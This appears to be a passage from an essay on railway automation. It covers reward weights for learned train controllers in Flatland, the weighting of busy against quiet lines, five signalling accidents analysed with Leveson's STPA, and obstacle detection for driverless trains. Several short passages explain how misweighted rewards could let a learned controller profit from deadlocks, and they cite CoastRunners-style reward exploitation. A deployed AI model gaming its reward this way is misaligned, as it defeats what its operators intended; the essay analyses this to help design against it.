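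The safety rule in this task is that no train may ever be in deadlock. Two trains that never set off would satisfy this rule, so the reward has to get them moving. It adds 1 point for progress towards the destination and 5 on arrival, and subtracts 0.01 per step and 5 for deadlock. The study doesn't specify whether a train earns the progress point for each cell or for the whole route. It gives a scaling distance for another task but not for Flatland.

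The table compares both readings for a train with 12 steps to travel six cells, assuming that the software applies the deadlock penalty once and that a stuck train keeps losing 0.01 per step.

| What the train does | 1 point per cell | 1 point for the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 6 steps | 10.94 | 5.94 |
| Waits 6 steps, then arrives | 10.88 | 5.88 |
| Never moves | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Deadlocks after 3 cells | −2.12 | −4.62 |

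On this small map, both readings give the order people would want. Arriving late is far better than staying at home, which is better than a deadlock.

On longer routes, the two readings lead to different behaviour. With one point per cell, a train that covers more than five cells before it deadlocks gains more points than the penalty removes. If it gets stuck after 20 cells, it scores 15 points more than a train that never left, although it blocks the line. A designer who used these weights unchanged on a larger map would reward deadlocks. With one point for the whole route, progress can never outweigh the penalty. If the software deducted 5 points for every step spent in deadlock, a train stuck for nine steps would lose 45 points, and the per-cell reading would reward deadlocks only on much longer routes.

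The weights also determine how much risk a train should take to avoid waiting. Suppose it can enter the single track now, with some chance of deadlock, or wait six steps and then go safely. With one point per cell, the train loses 0.06 points by waiting and 13.06 in a deadlock, compared with arriving directly. It should therefore enter immediately only if the chance of deadlock is below 0.06/13.06, or about 0.5 percent.

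The study also uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step. This means waiting lowers the return by about 0.67 points, because the train receives all its progress and arrival points six steps later. The acceptable risk rises to about 5 percent, more than ten times the level without discounting. Designers often choose the discount factor to make training work well, but here it affects how long a train will wait more than the step penalty does. A working shield prevents the train from taking this risk, but the choice of discount factor matters for controllers trained without a shield, which the study also tested.

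### Keeping dispatchers in charge

Human dispatchers make these decisions on most railways today. AI4REALNET, a European research project on railways, electricity grids and air traffic, is developing AI to work alongside such operators and uses Flatland for its railway problems. A dispatcher reviewing a proposed plan would notice at once if a fifth of the trains never left.

But a person in charge may judge success by the same poor measure. If Der Spiegel's account is right, people cancelled usable trains in response to a punctuality rate that left cancellations out. As with recorded driving, software trained to imitate those dispatchers would copy the habit, and the recorded decisions would not show which cancellations were made to improve the rate and which kept other trains moving.

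Asking dispatchers to compare outcomes may work better than copying their past decisions. In the junction example, an operator could ask them whether 400 people should lose five minutes so that 40 others avoid an hour's wait. Dispatchers can answer without thinking about the punctuality rate, and the operator can check whether passengers agree with them. Their answers would still reflect their experience of particular lines, so the software would need examples from quiet lines as well as busy ones.

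### Who should weigh busy lines against quiet ones

Every network-wide average contains such weights, even if nobody chose them. The German science programme Quarks cites older Deutsche Bahn figures in which overall punctuality was 94.1 percent, with 94.4 percent for local trains and 78.5 percent for long-distance trains. Long-distance trains must therefore have had a weight of only about 2 percent. Even if every long-distance train had been late, the overall rate would still have been above 92 percent.

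Weighting by passengers corrects this, but it can disadvantage quiet lines. If a branch train with 20 people always meets an express with 400 at the same junction, the branch train will nearly always wait. A commuter delayed three minutes a day loses 11 hours over 220 working days. Some commuters may give up and drive, which lowers the branch train's weight further and makes it wait even more often. Counting every train equally protects the branch line, but it gives a delay to 20 people the same weight as a delay to 400.

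A compromise is to minimise passengers' delay within limits that protect everyone, such as a maximum wait for any train at a junction and a rule that the last train of the evening waits for connecting passengers. Setting these limits is a political choice, because it determines how much delay passengers on busy lines should accept for the sake of people with fewer trains. The public authority that pays for the service seems better placed to make that choice than a software supplier or the operator, whose income may depend on the punctuality rate. The authority can consult passengers on both kinds of line and answer to voters for the result.

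The choice of method affects how easily the authority can change its priorities. The winning search program in the 2020 competition kept a new plan if it reduced the trains' total travel time, which counts every train equally. Its programmers could multiply each train's time by the number of people on board and leave most of the search unchanged. A learned controller's behaviour reflects the old priorities, so its developers would usually have to retrain and retest it.

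## Accidents traced to wrong or missing safety requirements

A poor priority rule at a junction delays passengers by minutes, but a gap in the rules that keep trains apart can kill them. Five failures of automated or computer-controlled railways between 2009 and 2019 show how such gaps arise. Nobody disputed the requirements (R in the formula D, S ⊢ R), which were that trains should not collide, pass a level crossing too fast or set off backwards. The faults were in the assumptions about the world (D) or the specification (S), and in one case in the program itself.

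### Fort Totten, 2009: an undetected train

Washington's Metro located its trains with track circuits, which are lengths of track with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The system treats the track as empty if the transmitter's signal reaches the receiver, and as occupied if it doesn't. A train's wheels and axles divert the signal away from the receiver. A cut wire or failed transmitter also stops the signal, which makes the trains behind stop unnecessarily but safely.

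This design relies on the receiver picking up a valid signal only when no train is there. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how this stopped being true on a 225-metre circuit near Fort Totten station. On 17 June 2009, technicians replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent, well within the permitted range. At that setting, an amplifier produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack and resembled the real one. For the next five days, the circuit missed almost every train.

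Most of those trains passed safely because they kept moving until they reached the next circuit. A train that the circuit does not detect receives no speed command, so its equipment brings it to a stop. Whether it stops inside the faulty circuit depends on its speed. A six-car train is about 137 metres long, so once it is fully inside the circuit, it has 88 metres of the circuit ahead of it. At an assumed braking rate of 1 m/s², a train travelling at 72 km/h needs about 200 metres to stop, so it rolls onto the next circuit, which detects it. A train travelling at 40 km/h needs only 62 metres, so it stops inside the faulty circuit, where the system cannot detect it.

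On 22 June, train 214 entered the circuit at about 40 km/h and stopped inside it. Its operator was driving manually and had slowed down for a train at the platform ahead, although the system would have allowed 72 km/h. Train 112, running automatically behind it, had also stopped. After 39 seconds, automatic train protection (ATP) authorised train 112 to run at 89 km/h, and it accelerated. Its operator came round a curve and applied the emergency brake, but it was too late to stop, and the trains collided at 71 km/h or more. She and eight other people died, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

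Automatic train operation (ATO) did what automatic train protection (ATP) allowed, and ATP had the wrong information, so only the operator could have prevented the collision. The NTSB notes that people tend to trust automation that has always worked, and that the operator had no reason to doubt it until she could see the other train.

The specification also lacked a rule that a detected train must next appear on the same track circuit or a neighbouring one. This rule would have exposed the fault on the first day, but ATP calculated each speed command from only the current state of the track circuits. The control centre's software did keep track of trains, but if one disappeared for 30 seconds, the software deleted it without an alarm. Its designers had added this deletion to remove false trains, because the system created more than 1,000 of them a week. Controllers also received about 8,000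 track-circuit alarms a week, far too many to treat each as a warning.

The transit authority had nearly discovered the problem after two near-collisions in 2005, when its engineers wrote a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew about the test. NTSB names the circuit failure and the failure to use the better test as the probable cause. It recommended removing all circuit modules of that generation, testing the others periodically, analysing every foreseeable way of losing track of a train and replacing the oldest carriages, which had crumpled badly. Hersman (2010), a member of the board, told Congress that the report made 23 recommendations. Washington stopped driving its trains automatically and has only recently started again.

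### The Cambrian line, 2017: restrictions that existed only on a screen

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, people drive the trains while ETCS sends them movement authorities and enforces speed limits. In October 2017, seven temporary restrictions were in force, all of them near level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reconstructs how all seven disappeared:

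1. Late on 19 October, the computer that issues movement authorities detected a conflict between two trains' authorities and restarted itself. Its designers intended this as a safe response, and it happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. The restart erased the temporary restrictions, because the computer kept them in memory that loses its contents.
3. A separate server should have sent the restrictions again, but part of its software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.
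4. The same part of the software supplied the signallers' screen. The screen therefore still showed the restrictions from before the restart, marked as active, and the server enabled the button for resuming service.
5. The procedure required the signallers to check the screen against a printed list. It matched, and they let the trains run.

The next morning, three trains ran along the line and their drivers reported nothing. A fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt, but a person at a crossing who could see 100 metres along the track would have 4.5 seconds' warning of a train at 80 km/h, compared with 12 seconds at 30 km/h.

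The safety argument depended on the signallers' check. Speed enforcement had to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the strictest grade, but the restriction server met only SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, added the human check to make up the difference. The check can do this only if the screen and the upload fail independently. If each fails in one restart out of 1,000, independent failures would coincide once in a million restarts, or about once in 90,000 years at 11 restarts a year. They would coincide about once in 90 years if a single fault caused both.

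Nobody wrote down that the two needed separate data paths. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software from them. The requirements required the screen to show the current restrictions at all times, but did not specify how to ensure this if part of the server failed. RAIB concludes that the Spanish team probably did not know that keeping the data paths independent mattered.

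Later checks also missed the gap. The hazard log, which records dangers and the measures against them, required the screen to match the computer that issues authorities, but the corresponding test did not check whether the two would still match after a software failure. An independent assessor asked for proof that somebody had assessed the original product, then accepted a review from a French high-speed project whose design was still changing. That project later moved its restrictions to memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo could have done the same in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

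RAIB made five recommendations. Among other things, it asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to improve how it assures the safety of complex software, and asked the supplier for a technical solution that would not depend on signallers checking the restrictions. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) reports that Britain's rail regulator had closed the final two recommendations more than six years after the incident.

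### Joo Koon, 2017: a train without its bubble

In November 2017, a new communications-based train control (CBTC) system controlled trains on the western extension of Singapore's East-West Line, and an older signalling system controlled them on the rest of the line. CBTC surrounds each train with a protective "bubble", a stretch of track that other trains may not enter.

The Straits Times (2017) explains that one train lost its bubble when it passed a trackside device at Clementi. This had no immediate effect, because the old system was keeping trains apart there. The train ran east to the end of the line and came back. Giam, an opposition member of parliament, commented on the Land Transport Authority's (LTA) findings in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*. He calculates that the train passed 49 stations in nearly two hours before its driver noticed a problem.

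The train then stopped at Joo Koon, in the area controlled by CBTC, to let its passengers off. A second train stopped behind it, then moved forward and hit it. Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, puts the number of injured at 37, including four staff. All of them left hospital within a week.

The second train's driver had little time to intervene. LTA first said that the trains stood 10.7 metres apart (Bernama, *Train was run inadvertently without software protection*), while Giam refers to 36 metres. If the second train accelerated at 1 m/s², it would have covered the shorter distance in 4.6 seconds and the longer one in 8.5. The driver could have prevented the collision by switching to manual driving beforehand, but neither drivers nor control-room staff knew that a train could lose its bubble (Khaw, 2018, *Oral Reply by Minister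 for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*).

Thales, which supplied the system, had not anticipated it either. According to Khaw, the bubble disappeared only after several failure conditions occurred in a particular order, and those conditions arose from running two signalling systems on one line. Thales corrected the software and agreed to set up a simulator in Singapore to test it under local conditions. The authorities also separated the extension from the rest of the line until the whole line could use CBTC. LTA's *Financial Penalties Imposed on SMRT for Two Rail Incidents* clears the operator, SMRT, of blame for the collision.

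### Tsuen Wan and Kanazawa, 2019

One night in March 2019, two trains without passengers collided at a crossover near Central station while Hong Kong's MTR was testing another Thales CBTC system on its Tsuen Wan line. Three computers could control that part of the line: one in charge, one ready to take over immediately and a third in reserve. The engineers were testing the switch to the third. The software failed to recreate the data showing that the two routes crossed, so the third computer allowed both trains to proceed. Hong Kong's investigators traced this to a programming error by the supplier. The intended requirement was clear enough, but the program did not meet it. MTR suspended the tests.

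That week, LTA's *Causes for Joo Koon Station Hong Kong MTR Incidents Different* stated, on preliminary information, that the two collisions had completely different causes. The mechanisms did differ, since Hong Kong was not running an old and a new system side by side. But in both cases, the software lost information about a danger during a changeover and then operated as if the danger did not exist.

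In June 2019, a driverless train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama set off from the terminus at Shin-Sugita in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring passengers. Trains reverse at a terminus, so the control equipment has to signal the new direction to the motors. On this train, the wire carrying that signal had broken. The motor controllers were built to keep the previous direction if they received no new one, so the train moved off in the direction it had been travelling when it arrived. A safer specification would have kept the train at the platform until the motors confirmed their new direction, and would have braked it as soon as it moved the wrong way.

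### What failed in each case

The table separates physical or data faults from errors in the safety argument, which can be a false assumption, a weak specification or a wrong requirement.

| Case | Component or data fault | Error in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten | Stray signal in a track circuit | False assumption: a valid signal means there is no train |
| Cambrian | Probably a corrupted database | Weak specification: nothing required the screen to be independent of the upload |
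| Joo Koon | Several failure conditions in sequence | False assumption: every train has a bubble |
| Tsuen Wan | None known | None of the three: the program did not do what its designers intended |
| Kanazawa | Broken wire | False assumption: the direction command always reaches the motors |

Four of the five cases therefore combine a fault with an error in the argument. One way to tell which matters more is to ask whether replacing the failed part would have made the railway safe again. In Yokohama, a new wire would have worked only until it broke too. In Wales, staff restored normal service the same afternoon by deleting the stored restrictions and re-entering them, which left the weakness in place. In Washington, a new module of the same design might have had the same fault. Technicians later tested 1,482 circuits and found stray oscillation in 290, but it was strong enough to need correction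 in only eight.

None of the five had a wrong requirement. In the Talerddig collision, investigated in a 2026 report, the requirement to stop in the loop was also right, but the assumed braking rate was wrong.

Except at Fort Totten, the immediate danger came from missing information. An empty list of restrictions allowed full line speed, a train without a bubble did not hold back the train behind it, and a missing direction command left the old direction in force. Designers can guard against this by making the system apply its strictest setting whenever data is missing. After a restart on the Cambrian line, for example, trains could crawl past every crossing until the computer had confirmed its restrictions. This would cause delays only about once a month.

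### Leveson's argument

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that when software contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its requirements specified, in a situation where those requirements were incomplete or wrong. Traditional safety engineering looks for parts that break, but software does not wear out, and it repeats the same instructions exactly. Making software more reliable, meaning that it follows its specification more closely, does not help if the specification is unsafe.

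She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A system can be dangerous even when every part works correctly, because the parts can act on mistaken information about each other. Her analysis includes managers, maintenance staff and regulators as well as machines, because these people also issue instructions and rely on reports of what happened.

The Cambrian case supports her view well. A more reliable database would have postponed the incident, but the design would still have had a safety check that failed together with the thing it was supposed to check. Joo Koon also supports her view, since Khaw attributes the collision to conditions that the software's designers had not anticipated. The Fort Totten accident began with a fault in the electronics, but her wider view accounts for the test that never reached the technicians. Tsuen Wan is a counterexample, because the intention was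 sound but the program did not follow it. Better programming and testing might have been enough to prevent that accident.

Five accidents are too few to show that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, especially when they are chosen because they illustrate requirements problems. The claim is also hard to refute, because after almost any accident an investigator can write a requirement that would have prevented it, such as "the train must not move if the direction wire breaks". The claim is more useful if it helps engineers find the missing requirement before an accident, and Leveson developed a method for doing this.

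### STPA applied to the Cambrian line

In this method, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the instructions that control the system and identify when each would be dangerous, even if nothing has broken. A fault tree, by contrast, works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. Analysts can apply STPA to the Cambrian line in four steps.

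The loss to prevent is a person killed or injured at a level crossing. The hazard is a train approaching a crossing too fast for people there to get clear. A railway can also list serious disruption as a loss, so that keeping trains stationary isn't an acceptable solution.

Signallers enter restrictions into the server, which passes them to the computer that issues authorities, and that computer sends speed limits to the trains. Feedback returns through the server to the signallers' screen. A diagram of this control structure is enough to show that instructions and feedback pass through the same server.

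STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to the signallers' control of restrictions and restarts.

| Way it can be dangerous | Example on the Cambrian line |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give it | Signallers do not enter a restriction that a crossing needs |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | Signallers resume service while the restrictions are missing |
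| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Signallers resume service before the upload has finished |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Signallers lift a restriction before people at the crossing can see far enough |

Analysts then ask why a competent person would give each unsafe instruction. Signallers might resume service while restrictions are missing because their screen shows them as loaded. The screen might be displaying old data because the software that should update it has stopped. If that software also uploads the restrictions, the upload and the screen updates fail together.

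This leads to testable requirements. The server must not enable the button for resuming service until the other computer has confirmed its restrictions through a separate path. The screen must show when its data last changed and raise an alarm if updates stop. RAIB concludes that either of two similar measures, separate data paths or monitoring of the software that failed, would have prevented the loss.

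This example makes STPA look better than it is, because the answer was known before the analysis began. The project had already listed a wrong display as dangerous in its hazard log, which is roughly what the first three steps of STPA would find. It missed an underlying cause, which was that two functions shared one piece of software. STPA would have found this only if the analysts had kept asking about causes and someone had shown them how the server worked internally.

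A fault tree could have found it too, if the analysts had checked whether the upload and the display failed independently. Fault trees also depend on what analysts include in them. The consultants who prepared one for Washington's Metro in 1980 looked for events that could lead to collisions, but according to the NTSB they did not examine failures of the train control components. STPA might have led them to ask what would happen if the system registered an occupied track as empty. They would still have needed knowledge of electronics to identify stray signals in an amplifier as a cause.

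To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to give separate teams the same unfinished railway design and equal time, then record which dangers each team found and missed. Reanalysing a famous accident with a new method cannot provide this comparison.

### Do these accidents count as misalignment?

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people wanted. A signalling engineer could reasonably object that the word does not fit here, because the track circuit in Washington and the motor controller in Yokohama did not pursue anything. Engineers found and corrected the causes with ordinary methods. If a missing data path counts as misalignment, so does almost every design error, and the term no longer identifies a particular kind of problem.

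The reply is that the failures have the same origin, since in each case the machine followed a text that differed from what people wanted. Much like an algorithm learning from a reward, the team in Spain that built the restriction server had to work from a text that left out something its writers took for granted. On this view, the gap between intention and text is what matters, whether a programmer or a training process turns the text into behaviour.

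Both sides have a point, but the objection to the word "misalignment" is right. It is clearer to call these cases specification failures and to keep "misalignment" for systems that pursue an objective. Training in the CoastRunners game searched for whatever raised the score, and none of these five railways involved any such search. Their designers also didn't write down a wrong goal, the way Deutsche Bahn arguably did with a punctuality rate that leaves out cancelled trains.

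Requirements tracing, independent feedback and tests with failed components address the weaknesses on the Cambrian line, and a learned controller would need them too. But they would not reveal a reward that gives a late train a higher score than a punctual one. Detecting that error requires the comparison of scores described earlier.

### What the cases mean for learned controllers

These accidents show what could go wrong around a learned controller. If one had been driving train 112, it would have received the same authority to run at 89 km/h, and a shield relying on the same track circuit would have let it accelerate. A camera with a view of the stopped train might have helped, but the curve hid that train from the operator until it was too late. None of the five systems learned its objective, so the accidents provide no evidence about how often learned controllers exploit a reward.

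The Cambrian incident was discovered because a driver questioned his display. British drivers have to read a weekly notice of temporary restrictions, so he had a source of information independent of the faulty server, but three drivers before him had reported nothing. A railway that removes the driver loses this check unless its designers replace it, for example by giving the train a copy of the restrictions from a separate source.

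Learned driving could also expose old faults without exploiting them. The track circuit at Fort Totten had failed to detect almost every train for five days, and the collision happened after a train entered slowly enough to stop inside it. A controller trained to save energy might often approach a queue slowly, because speeding up only to brake wastes energy. On a line with such a fault, it would stop undetected more often than a controller that drove at the permitted speed, although both kept to every limit. Engineers who introduce a new way of driving therefore have to recheck assumptions that years of service seemed to confirm, because that service tested the railway only with the old way of driving.

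## The driver's other duties: obstacles, doors and emergencies

Some assumptions that years of service seem to confirm depend on the driver. A signalling system doesn't have to handle fallen trees, trapped coats or frightened passengers as long as somebody in the cab does. At GoA4, engineers have to write those duties into the specification or give them to somebody else.

### What the rulebook leaves to judgement

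For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight current and former railway workers found through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Drivers spend weeks or months riding in the cab before they take an exam on a new route, because they need to know well in advance where the signals and level crossings are. Most trains also carry a guard, who deals with fires and passengers' problems and can stop the train. The drivers' handbook lets a driver overrule the guard or the signaller with "good enough reason", a condition that no engineer can program as it stands. The interviewees did not want driverless trains. ASLEF has an interest in that answer, but their descriptions of the job are useful regardless.

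| Duty | What a driver judges | What engineers have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the track | Whether a shape ahead is a child or a plastic bag | The size and position of an object that should trigger the horn or the brakes |
| Watching the platform edge | Whether someone is about to step forward | How close is too close, and for how long |
| Closing the doors | Whether a hand or a coat is in the way | The smallest object that the doors must detect, and what happens after several failed attempts to close |
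| Noticing odd noises and smells | Whether the train seems right | Which sensors to fit, and which readings take the train out of service |
| Looking after passengers | Whether they are calm enough to wait | Who speaks to them, how soon, and who may order an evacuation |

Fences and platform doors greatly reduce the first two duties on metros. Platform doors create a new problem, though, because a person can end up between them and the train.

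### Trapped between two sets of doors

On 22 January 2022, platform doors caught an elderly woman as she got off a train at Qi'an Road station on Shanghai's driverless Line 15. Staff went to help her, but she died. Public accounts do not settle the exact sequence of door signals and staff actions, so the accident can't show which rule, if any, somebody broke. The following sequence is an illustration of how every part could follow its own rule, not a reconstruction:

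1. A passenger gets off late, and the train doors close behind her. Nothing blocks them, so they lock and report that they are closed.
2. The platform door touches her and reopens, as it should. After several attempts, it stops trying and reports a fault.
3. A member of staff follows the procedure for a faulty door and isolates it, which tells the signalling system to ignore it. Railways need this procedure because one broken door would otherwise stop the whole line.
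4. The train may leave when all its own doors are locked and every platform door is either closed or isolated. Both conditions now hold, so it leaves.

In the formula D, S ⊢ R, the requirement R is that nobody is in the gap when the train moves. Under the specification S, the system checks only the doors. Proving R therefore depends on the domain assumption D that nobody is standing at an isolated door, and that assumption is least reliable just after a door has failed to close.

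Designers can fit a sensor that monitors the gap itself and keeps working when the door is isolated. They can also program the train to stay put after a door is isolated until a member of staff separately confirms that the gap is empty. Both measures delay trains, and a sensor that reacts to every bag strap would stop them so often that staff might start to override it by habit.

### When a stopped train is in danger

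A safe state is the condition a system is designed to enter when something fails. On railways, this usually means stopping the train, because a stationary train can't run into anything and train protection keeps other trains away from it. But stopping is only safe if the people on board can safely stay where they are.

On 6 November 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of a night express in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. The rules required crews to stop immediately if a train caught fire, and this crew did. The train lost power and could not leave the tunnel. Thirty people died and more than 700 were injured. Three years earlier, another crew had broken the rule in the same tunnel and driven a burning train into the open. Nobody died, but the railway disciplined the crew. After the 1972 fire, the railway changed the rule so that a burning train would keep going until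 it had left the tunnel.

Railways elsewhere now work in a similar way. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, many metros let the train run on to the next platform, where people can get out and firefighters can reach them. European rules require trains built for the longest tunnels to keep their traction and brakes working for 15 minutes during a fire, which is enough to cover 20 km at 80 km/h. The new rule of continuing to the next station needs exceptions too, because that station may be full of smoke.

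A train without power can become dangerous gradually. On 2 March 2018, ice on the conductor rail left several trains standing near Lewisham in south-east London. The trains were in their safe state, but passengers eventually opened doors themselves and climbed down beside a live rail, onto lines that were still open to traffic.

Operators therefore try to get a failing train to a platform, even at low speed. If they can't, they send another train to rescue it, or cut the current and stop traffic on neighbouring lines before anyone gets out. Suppose a rescue train needs 40 minutes to arrive and engineers hope to restore power within 30. If the control centre waits for the repair before calling the rescue train, passengers may be stuck for 70 minutes. If it calls the train at once, they wait at most 40. A GoA4 specification needs to set a deadline for deciding whether to call a rescue train,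 and to assign someone to talk to the passengers while they wait.

### One real alarm in 101

An obstacle detector can miss something on the track or report an obstacle that isn't there. Suppose a train meets one real obstacle per 100,000 km, and its detector catches every one but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, it raises 100 false alarms and one correct one, so only 1 alarm in 101 is for a real obstacle.

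The detector in this example is already very accurate. A train travelling at 100 km/h takes ten hours to cover 1,000 km. If its camera takes ten pictures a second, the detector examines 360,000 pictures for each false alarm. Most of its alarms are false because real obstacles are so rare.

False alarms can injure people, because an emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor. Suppose a detector misses one obstacle in ten, and a more sensitive setting would miss only one in 100 but raise ten times as many false alarms. Over a million kilometres with ten real obstacles, the sensitive setting would detect 0.9 more obstacles on average and cause 9,000 more false stops. If one emergency stop in 2,000 injures somebody, the extra stops would injure 4.5 people on average, or five for each extra obstacle detected. Which setting is better depends on what the obstacles are. Bruising five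 passengers may be acceptable to save a child, but not to avoid hitting a branch.

Delays matter as well. One union safety officer told Hunter and colleagues that the railway has a duty to stay open, because people who can't take the train will drive, which is more dangerous.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each sensor independently misses 10 percent of obstacles, the pair misses 19 percent. A graded response seems more promising. Sounding the horn injures nobody, so the train can do it on weak evidence and save the emergency brake for strong evidence. The horn may give a person on the track time to get away, but it doesn't help if the obstacle is a fallen tree.

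Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a trial of a demonstration train whose detector was trained on labelled images. The detector correctly identified people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops, and missed mainly distant objects and objects in crowded scenes. Most false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on a platform and from trains on the next track in a curve, both of which a driver dismisses at a glance. The train ran among other traffic, but conditions were controlled and operations went to plan, so the trial gives little indication of how often the detector would miss objects or raise false alarms in ordinary service.

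ProRail's *Automatic shunting Oosterhout* (2023) describes an earlier Dutch trial of a freight locomotive fitted with automatic driving, several cameras and a radar. A driver stayed on board throughout to intervene if anything unexpected happened.

### How good does a detector have to be?

Railways have long had safety targets for equipment, but not for detecting obstacles such as fallen trees. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) found no widely accepted measure linking railway safety requirements to the work of AI developers, and proposed a preliminary one so that developers could start comparing results.

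The obvious target is to match a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that EU Regulation 402/2013 lets a railway show that a risk is acceptable by comparing a new system with an existing one that has a proven safety record, performs similar functions through similar interfaces, and works in similar conditions. Experts broadly agree that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A detector that uses other kinds of sensor needs a further argument that it is at least as safe, but that argument also requires a figure for the driver's performance.

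Tagiew and Balaji collected the distances at which drivers detect objects. The table gives some of them.

| Object | Type of evidence | Distance at detection |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | German field tests | 400 m |
| Passenger car | German field tests | 300 m |
| Person | German field tests | 240 m |
| Person or car at night | German field tests | Under 60 m |
| Adult-sized target | Russian field tests in clear conditions | 323 m on average, from 147 to 600 m |
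| Child-sized target | Russian field tests in clear conditions | 186 m on average, from 106 to 320 m |
| Tree | Japanese accident records | 60 m (median), from 50 to 130 m |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident records | 30 m (median), from 7 to 100 m |

The last two rows probably make drivers look worse than they are, because a rock that the driver sees in time may never appear in accident records. Field tests have the opposite bias if drivers know to expect something.

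Even a driver with good eyesight often can't stop in time. At a braking rate of 1 m/s², a train can stop within 240 metres only from 79 km/h or less, and within 60 metres only from 39 km/h or less, even if the driver reacts instantly. Tagiew and Balaji cite an estimate, based on accidents in one European region between January 2022 and January 2024, that drivers avoid about 28 percent of possible collisions in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent) and 12 percent across all conditions.

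Most collisions that drivers avoid go unrecorded, so the analysis estimated how often obstacles occur from accident rates at night and in curves, where drivers can't see an obstacle in time to stop. If more people walk on the tracks by day than at night, this method underestimates how many daytime collisions drivers avoid.

Taken at face value, the 12 percent figure means that a detector matching human drivers would let the train hit 88 out of 100 obstacles. Passengers might expect more from a machine, especially at night, since some sensors work without daylight. But a requirement to stop for every obstacle would keep driverless trains off fast lines even where they would be safer than the trains running now. Matching the driver seems a reasonable minimum, provided that the railway checks it separately for day, night, children and small objects, because an average could hide that a detector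 is worse at spotting people than cars.

To get better figures, a German government research centre funded simulator tests with 43 qualified drivers, which produced 711 measurements. At simulated speeds of 40, 100 and 160 km/h, the drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, on or near the track. Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues also measured professional drivers' reaction times in a simulator, and ran an online study of people who do not drive trains (*When Something Is in the Way*).

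Reaction time is easy to measure in a simulator because the cube appears at a known moment. But one set of routes had eight cubes in about 31 km, or one every 4 km, which is roughly 25,000 times as often as in the example with one obstacle per 100,000 km. The drivers therefore had far more reason to stay alert than in ordinary driving. They also knew that they would not hit the cube and did not have to brake. Tagiew and Balaji point out that the cleaned data omit the number of cubes that drivers missed. The data therefore show how quickly drivers react to the obstacles they notice, but setting a safety target also requires knowing how often they fail to notice one.

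### Perception, decision and driving

For main lines, European researchers have divided the driver's work among four on-board modules. Idrovo, Zabalegui and colleagues, in *Driving the future of autonomous train operation*, describe what each one does:

- **Perception** uses sensors to detect and recognise objects, such as a fallen tree or a road vehicle on an unprotected level crossing.
- **The processing module** decides how to respond to incidents on the track or on board. It takes over the decisions of the driver and the attendant.
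- **The repository** collects the map, timetable, mission and train data, checks them and passes them on.
- **The driving module** drives the train from stop to stop, as automatic train operation (ATO) already does at GoA2.

Automatic train protection (ATP) remains separate from all four and does not react to a tree across the line. Perception has to detect the tree, and the processing module has to decide whether to brake.

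In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste and Viacava (2025) examined what could happen if the processing, repository or driving module failed. They found that such failures could cause accidents with several deaths, although existing protections such as ATP would prevent some of them. Engineers designed those protections for trains with drivers, so Foreste and Viacava had to reassess how much each would help without one.

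The designers had assumed that the driving module needed only "basic integrity", the least demanding level of safety assurance. That level would keep the module compatible with GoA2 trains and make it cheaper to develop. The analysis could not confirm that this level was enough. At GoA4, no driver can step in when the module behaves unexpectedly.

Foreste and Viacava also needed more detail on how the railway would handle emergencies and communicate with passengers, though they note that another part of the project might already have supplied it. An earlier analysis had found some of the same safety problems in an older version of the specification. The designers had fixed only some of them, because the safety experts had mostly just given them a list of hazards.

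### AutomatedTrain

The German research project AutomatedTrain tackled a much smaller task, moving an empty train between its parking track and its first or last station. The project limits the speed to 40 km/h and leaves out level crossings, according to *AutomatedTrain* (2025) by Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the rail digitalisation programme that coordinates the project. ETCS keeps trains apart, so the detector doesn't have to prevent collisions between them.

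When the detector finds something on the track, the processing module calculates the braking distance and sounds the horn. It then applies the service brake or the emergency brake, depending on which zone the object is in. The emergency command bypasses ETCS and goes straight to the vehicle's control system, which saves time and simplifies approval. The detector also compares its readings with a digital map to avoid classifying a signal post as an obstacle.

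The design does not use AI or machine learning in any safety function. The detector does not distinguish a child from a cardboard box, so the train responds to both in the same way. This removes the risk of mistaking the child for the box, but the train also has to brake for boxes. That is worthwhile at 40 km/h. With a braking rate of 1 m/s² and two seconds for the brakes to take effect, the train stops in about 84 metres, and nobody is standing on board. At 160 km/h, it would need almost 1,100 metres, and false alarms would be much more disruptive.

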